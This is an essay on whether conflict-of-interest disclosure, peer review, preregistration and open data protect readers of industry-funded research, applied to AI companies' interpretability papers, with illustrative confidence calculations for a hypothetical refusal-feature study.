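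The experiment may also exaggerate how much doctors notice funding. As NEJM's blog explained, the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying disclosure. For *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues hid their purpose from participants. They gave 354 French general practitioners each a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. A third of the doctors saw no funding information, a third saw the funder's name, and a third saw the funder's name and the authors' conflicts of interest.

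Naming the funder raised doctors' average confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Also disclosing the conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4 points compared with no information. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to detect only large effects, and its 95% interval for full disclosure runs from a drop of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.4, so it doesn't rule out a moderate discount.

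Dutch psychiatrists behaved much like the French doctors. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that disclosing industry funding made no clear difference to how reliable they considered a trial of a fictional antipsychotic, although they were critical of the industry. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive result. Readers may say they discount company research, and may do so when an experiment draws their attention to funding, but may still overlook a funding line in ordinary reading.

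### Reviewers who knew about the conflicts

Peer reviewers read more carefully than most people and can influence what a journal publishes. In *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested whether seeing authors' disclosures affects reviewers' judgement. They worked with the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which normally shows these disclosures to editors but not to reviewers. Over almost four years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 real manuscripts. The researchers showed the disclosures to only some of each manuscript's reviewers. The reviewers didn't know the authors' names.

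The average rating was 2.70 out of 5 without the disclosures and 2.74 with them. Among manuscripts whose authors had reported a conflict, it was 2.85 without them and 2.96 with them. According to the 95% interval, disclosure probably lowered these ratings by less than 0.05 points, if at all.

The researchers later asked the reviewers what rating they would have given if they had been in the other group. Their answers hardly differed from their actual ratings, yet the reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests this was likely because nobody had given them clear guidelines on how a conflict should affect their assessment.

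The result is strong evidence that disclosure didn't change these reviewers' ratings, but weaker evidence that it didn't change their beliefs. The main rating measured how desirable reviewers found a manuscript for publication. A reviewer could think a company's trial deserved publication and still want it repeated before prescribing the drug.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also affect the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and wrote the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. The researchers told only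 some of the estimators about the second group's conflict of interest.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for 147 students and six jars, which were worth $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice |
|---|---|
| Paid for the estimator's accuracy | $16.48 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 |

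Estimators who knew about the conflict needed to subtract an extra $4 from the advice to do as well as those who didn't know. They subtracted less than that, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with more.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a later study in which people judged biased advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came first.

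People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or 50% too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down, didn't measurably reduce its influence. A striking percentage in a company's paper may influence readers in the same way, even if they know the company wrote the paper.

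Unlike the advisers, AI researchers aren't paid more when readers make bigger errors, and colleagues elsewhere may expose an exaggeration. Their papers also name their employer, with or without a conflict statement. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss the argument that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harmful effects. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A sincere researcher with an unconscious bias would not give readers that clue.

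Loewenstein and colleagues report that disclosure did lead people to give less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. This worked only when they got both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Readers of a company's interpretability paper on a closed model seldom have a second report to compare it with.

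### Ties that authors leave out

Disclosure helps readers only when authors make it. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or collaborated with their employees, within the period covered by each journal's rules. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles contained enough information for readers to identify one. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one of these ties.

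When the researchers compared public records with editors' CVs, they found that the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Finding no company money in a search for an author is therefore only weak evidence that the author received none.

These figures count ties and don't show whether those ties biased the research. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and a past paper with one Microsoft employee is a much weaker interest than a large grant from Meta. The researchers also counted a tie to any of the four companies, even if the article concerned a different company's platform. They haven't released their data because it would identify individuals, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the classifications. But the researchers confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand using a second source.

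Medical authors seem to disclose more. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies* identified 116 authors with relevant payments in 21 studies of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, and 77% of them had disclosed everything. The comparison is rough because one study counts articles and the other counts authors, and because payments are easier to define than collaborations. Doctors in the United States also know that anyone can catch an omission, because the government publishes companies' payments to them.

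*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* attributes the missing disclosures mainly to the field's habits rather than to deliberate concealment of funding. It describes researchers who named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests. In interpretability, the risk of an undisclosed interest is greatest in papers by academics, because a university address doesn't reveal a company fellowship, free computing power or shares. Employees of AI companies have a larger interest, but their affiliation makes it much easier to see.

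### What reviewers can see

Peer review is meant to catch poor methods and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Reviewers can notice that a steering experiment has no random baseline, that a method has outperformed only weak alternatives, or that an abstract overstates the results. A reviewer of Lindsey's introspection paper could have asked for the control that Singh and colleagues later added, which used a strange prompt but no injection.

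However, reviewers see only what authors send them. If a company tried a method on five behaviours and wrote up the one success, the manuscript may omit the other four. Reviewers also can't tell whether a reported percentage is correct without the data, and with a closed model they can't generate the data themselves.

Reviewers can partly overcome this by asking for a new test instead of a longer explanation. In the refusal example, a reviewer could ask the company to repeat the test once, on prompts the reviewer has written. The company's selective report justified 51% confidence. If the new test is as reliable as the original, a success would raise a reader's confidence to 89%, as an outside replication would. The company might withdraw the paper if the test fails, but that wouldn't weaken a published success, provided the company ran the new test only once.

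Reviewers and editors may have conflicts too. In the social media study, editors with recent ties to one of the four companies handled 35% of the articles that had academic editors, and none of the articles disclosed those ties. About 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals printed had recent ties, though they may have told the editors privately. About 11% of the articles handled by editors with company ties came from those editors' own recent co-authors, while the researchers found no case of an editor without such ties handling a recent co-author's article.

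NeurIPS tries to prevent the most obvious conflicts by requiring authors and reviewers to declare institutional and personal ones, as its *Main Track Handbook* explains. Under the 2025 rules, NeurIPS hid a paper from reviewers who had declared a conflict with the same institution as an author, based on the previous three years. Personal conflicts included family, doctoral supervision and collaboration within three years. An Anthropic employee therefore shouldn't review a colleague's paper. An academic who has an Anthropic grant but has never worked with the authors doesn't clearly fit either category, though people could report other relationships that would make a review unfair.

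### How companies' interpretability papers get reviewed

Interpretability papers that companies submit to conferences go through the same review as anyone else's, but no journal editor can require another experiment before Anthropic publishes a paper on its own *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

Anthropic has published comments and replications by outside researchers alongside some of its papers. Its 2022 paper on superposition, the way a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, includes replications by researchers at other organisations, including DeepMind and OpenAI. This is more than most journals offer, because reviewers usually only read a paper, whereas these researchers rebuilt parts of it. But they were working with tiny networks that anyone could train, and couldn't have done the same for a paper about Claude. Anthropic also invited the commentators, so their approval is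 weaker evidence than approval from critics chosen by an editor.

The June 2026 bulletin went through a lighter process. Der and colleagues name an editor for their report on SAEs trained on whole conversational turns, but the bulletin contains no outside comments. According to its introduction, some items are minor findings that the team is unlikely ever to turn into a paper. Publishing these informally reduces selective publication, since a conference might reject them as too small and the team might otherwise leave them unpublished. Requiring full peer review for everything could therefore make the public record less complete. Der and colleagues also used an open-weight model and a public set of conversations, so outsiders can check the results.

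Critics can respond after publication too, as Casper did to *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their comments may be as good as a reviewer's, but they come too late to change the first news reports, and the company doesn't have to answer them.

### Registering a study after a private first look

Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from changing their hypothesis, measure or analysis once they have seen the results. They publish a time-stamped plan before the study begins, which readers can compare with the finished paper. If everyone has to register, readers can also see which studies were never published. In Oostrom's research, the sponsorship effect shrank after leading journals began to require registration, though that may not be the only reason.

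A company can register its plan before a test without giving readers the protection they expect. Suppose a company's claim that a feature causes refusals is false. Its researchers privately suppress the feature on five sets of prompts, and refusals fall on only one set, because something about the wording of those prompts makes the model easy to disturb. The researchers then register a plan that names the feature, the measure and that set of prompts, run the test again, and get the result they predicted.

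The researchers have followed the registered plan exactly, but the test could hardly have failed, because a finished model given the same prompt performs almost the same computation every time. A repeated drug trial, by contrast, needs new patients, who may respond differently. A reader who takes the registration at face value would be 77% sure of the claim, although the evidence justifies only 51%.

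Exploring first is fine, because researchers have to find a feature before they can make a prediction about it. The problem is testing the prediction on the same material that led them to it. If outsiders chose new prompts after the company had registered its feature and measure, a successful test on those prompts would raise a reader's confidence from 51% to 89%. The new success would justify 77% confidence even if the company had explored so much that its own success was worthless as evidence. The same precaution would help with academic work on open-weight models.

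For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the research begins and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, so neither the editors nor the authors can suppress a disappointing finding. But the promise covers only studies that researchers choose to submit, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that a company could still look at its data before submitting a plan.

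The company can also limit what the study can find. Meta is working with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes registered reports, to give four laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platform. The laboratories are not allowed to ask for the specific content the teenagers saw, so they could carry out their registered plans perfectly and still be unable to detect harm from that content.

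Researchers also often depart from their plans. One of the studies of Meta and the 2020 US election disclosed about three dozen departures. Many of these may have been justified, but each one gives researchers a chance to make a choice after seeing the data, and few readers will check them all.

For interpretability, the most useful part of registration may be the list of studies. If a company registered every substantial study at its start, readers could count how many were never published. They could then tell whether a published success was one of three studies or one of thirty, even without knowing what the others found.

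### Releasing all the features

Open release is meant to reduce the need for trust. Published code lets outsiders find unreported settings and errors in the analysis. Released weights for the model and its sparse autoencoder (SAE) let them run new experiments, such as the outside tests of Gemma and Llama.

A release is more helpful when readers can choose which features to check. If a company publishes every feature in a sparse autoencoder, a sceptic can pick 100 at random and check their labels. If 70 of those labels are accurate, the true share for the whole autoencoder is probably between about 60% and 80%. Readers can't estimate that share from features the company picked because they were attractive, whether it publishes 20 or many more.

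Companies have reasons to keep their best models closed, but they can still release substantial data about them. Anthropic could keep Claude's weights private and, for every feature in an SAE, publish the label, a random sample of the passages that activate it and a steering score. Outsiders would have to trust its measurements, but they could see whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature was typical.

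Even a complete release leaves out the company's abandoned experiments unless it includes a record of them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* argues that a company that chooses which data and code to share can look open without exposing the part most likely to contain a problem. Readers can learn little from polished code for the final chart about how the researchers arrived at it.

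### An example of a useful disclosure

A conventional conflict statement on the refusal paper might say that the authors work for the company and own its shares. Readers would have guessed as much. A more useful statement would tell them what the company controlled and what the paper leaves out. With invented details, it might read:

> All six authors work for the company and own its shares. The company's policy team read the paper and could have blocked it, but asked for no changes. Before suppressing any features, we chose this one from 40 candidates because it responded most strongly to dangerous requests. We ran the refusal test on five sets of prompts. It succeeded on three, and we report all five results. When we suppressed 100 random features as a comparison, the test succeeded for ten of them. We abandoned a similar study of a larger model because suppressing the feature made its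 answers unreadable. We have released the prompts, the code and the scores for all 40 candidates, but outsiders cannot examine the model.

The number of attempts should affect a reader's confidence in the claim far more than the sentence about shares, which should hardly affect it. Without that number, a reader who suspected five attempts would be 51% sure that the feature causes refusals. Learning that three of the five succeeded would raise that to 92%, if the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of success when the claim is true. The statement also reports ten successes with 100 random features, which suggests a false-positive rate of about 10%. The calculation depends on this rate, and readers would otherwise have had to guess it.

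The abandoned study is a reason not to assume that the finding applies to larger models. It is reassuring that the researchers didn't test all 40 features and keep the one that worked best. Readers still have to take the company's word for all of this, but a false count would be a misstatement that a former employee could expose, whereas leaving the count out breaks no rule.

A company that succeeded once in five attempts would have good reason not to volunteer that number, so journals and conferences would have to require the same statement from every author, including academics. They would need to ask for it before review so that reviewers could use it.
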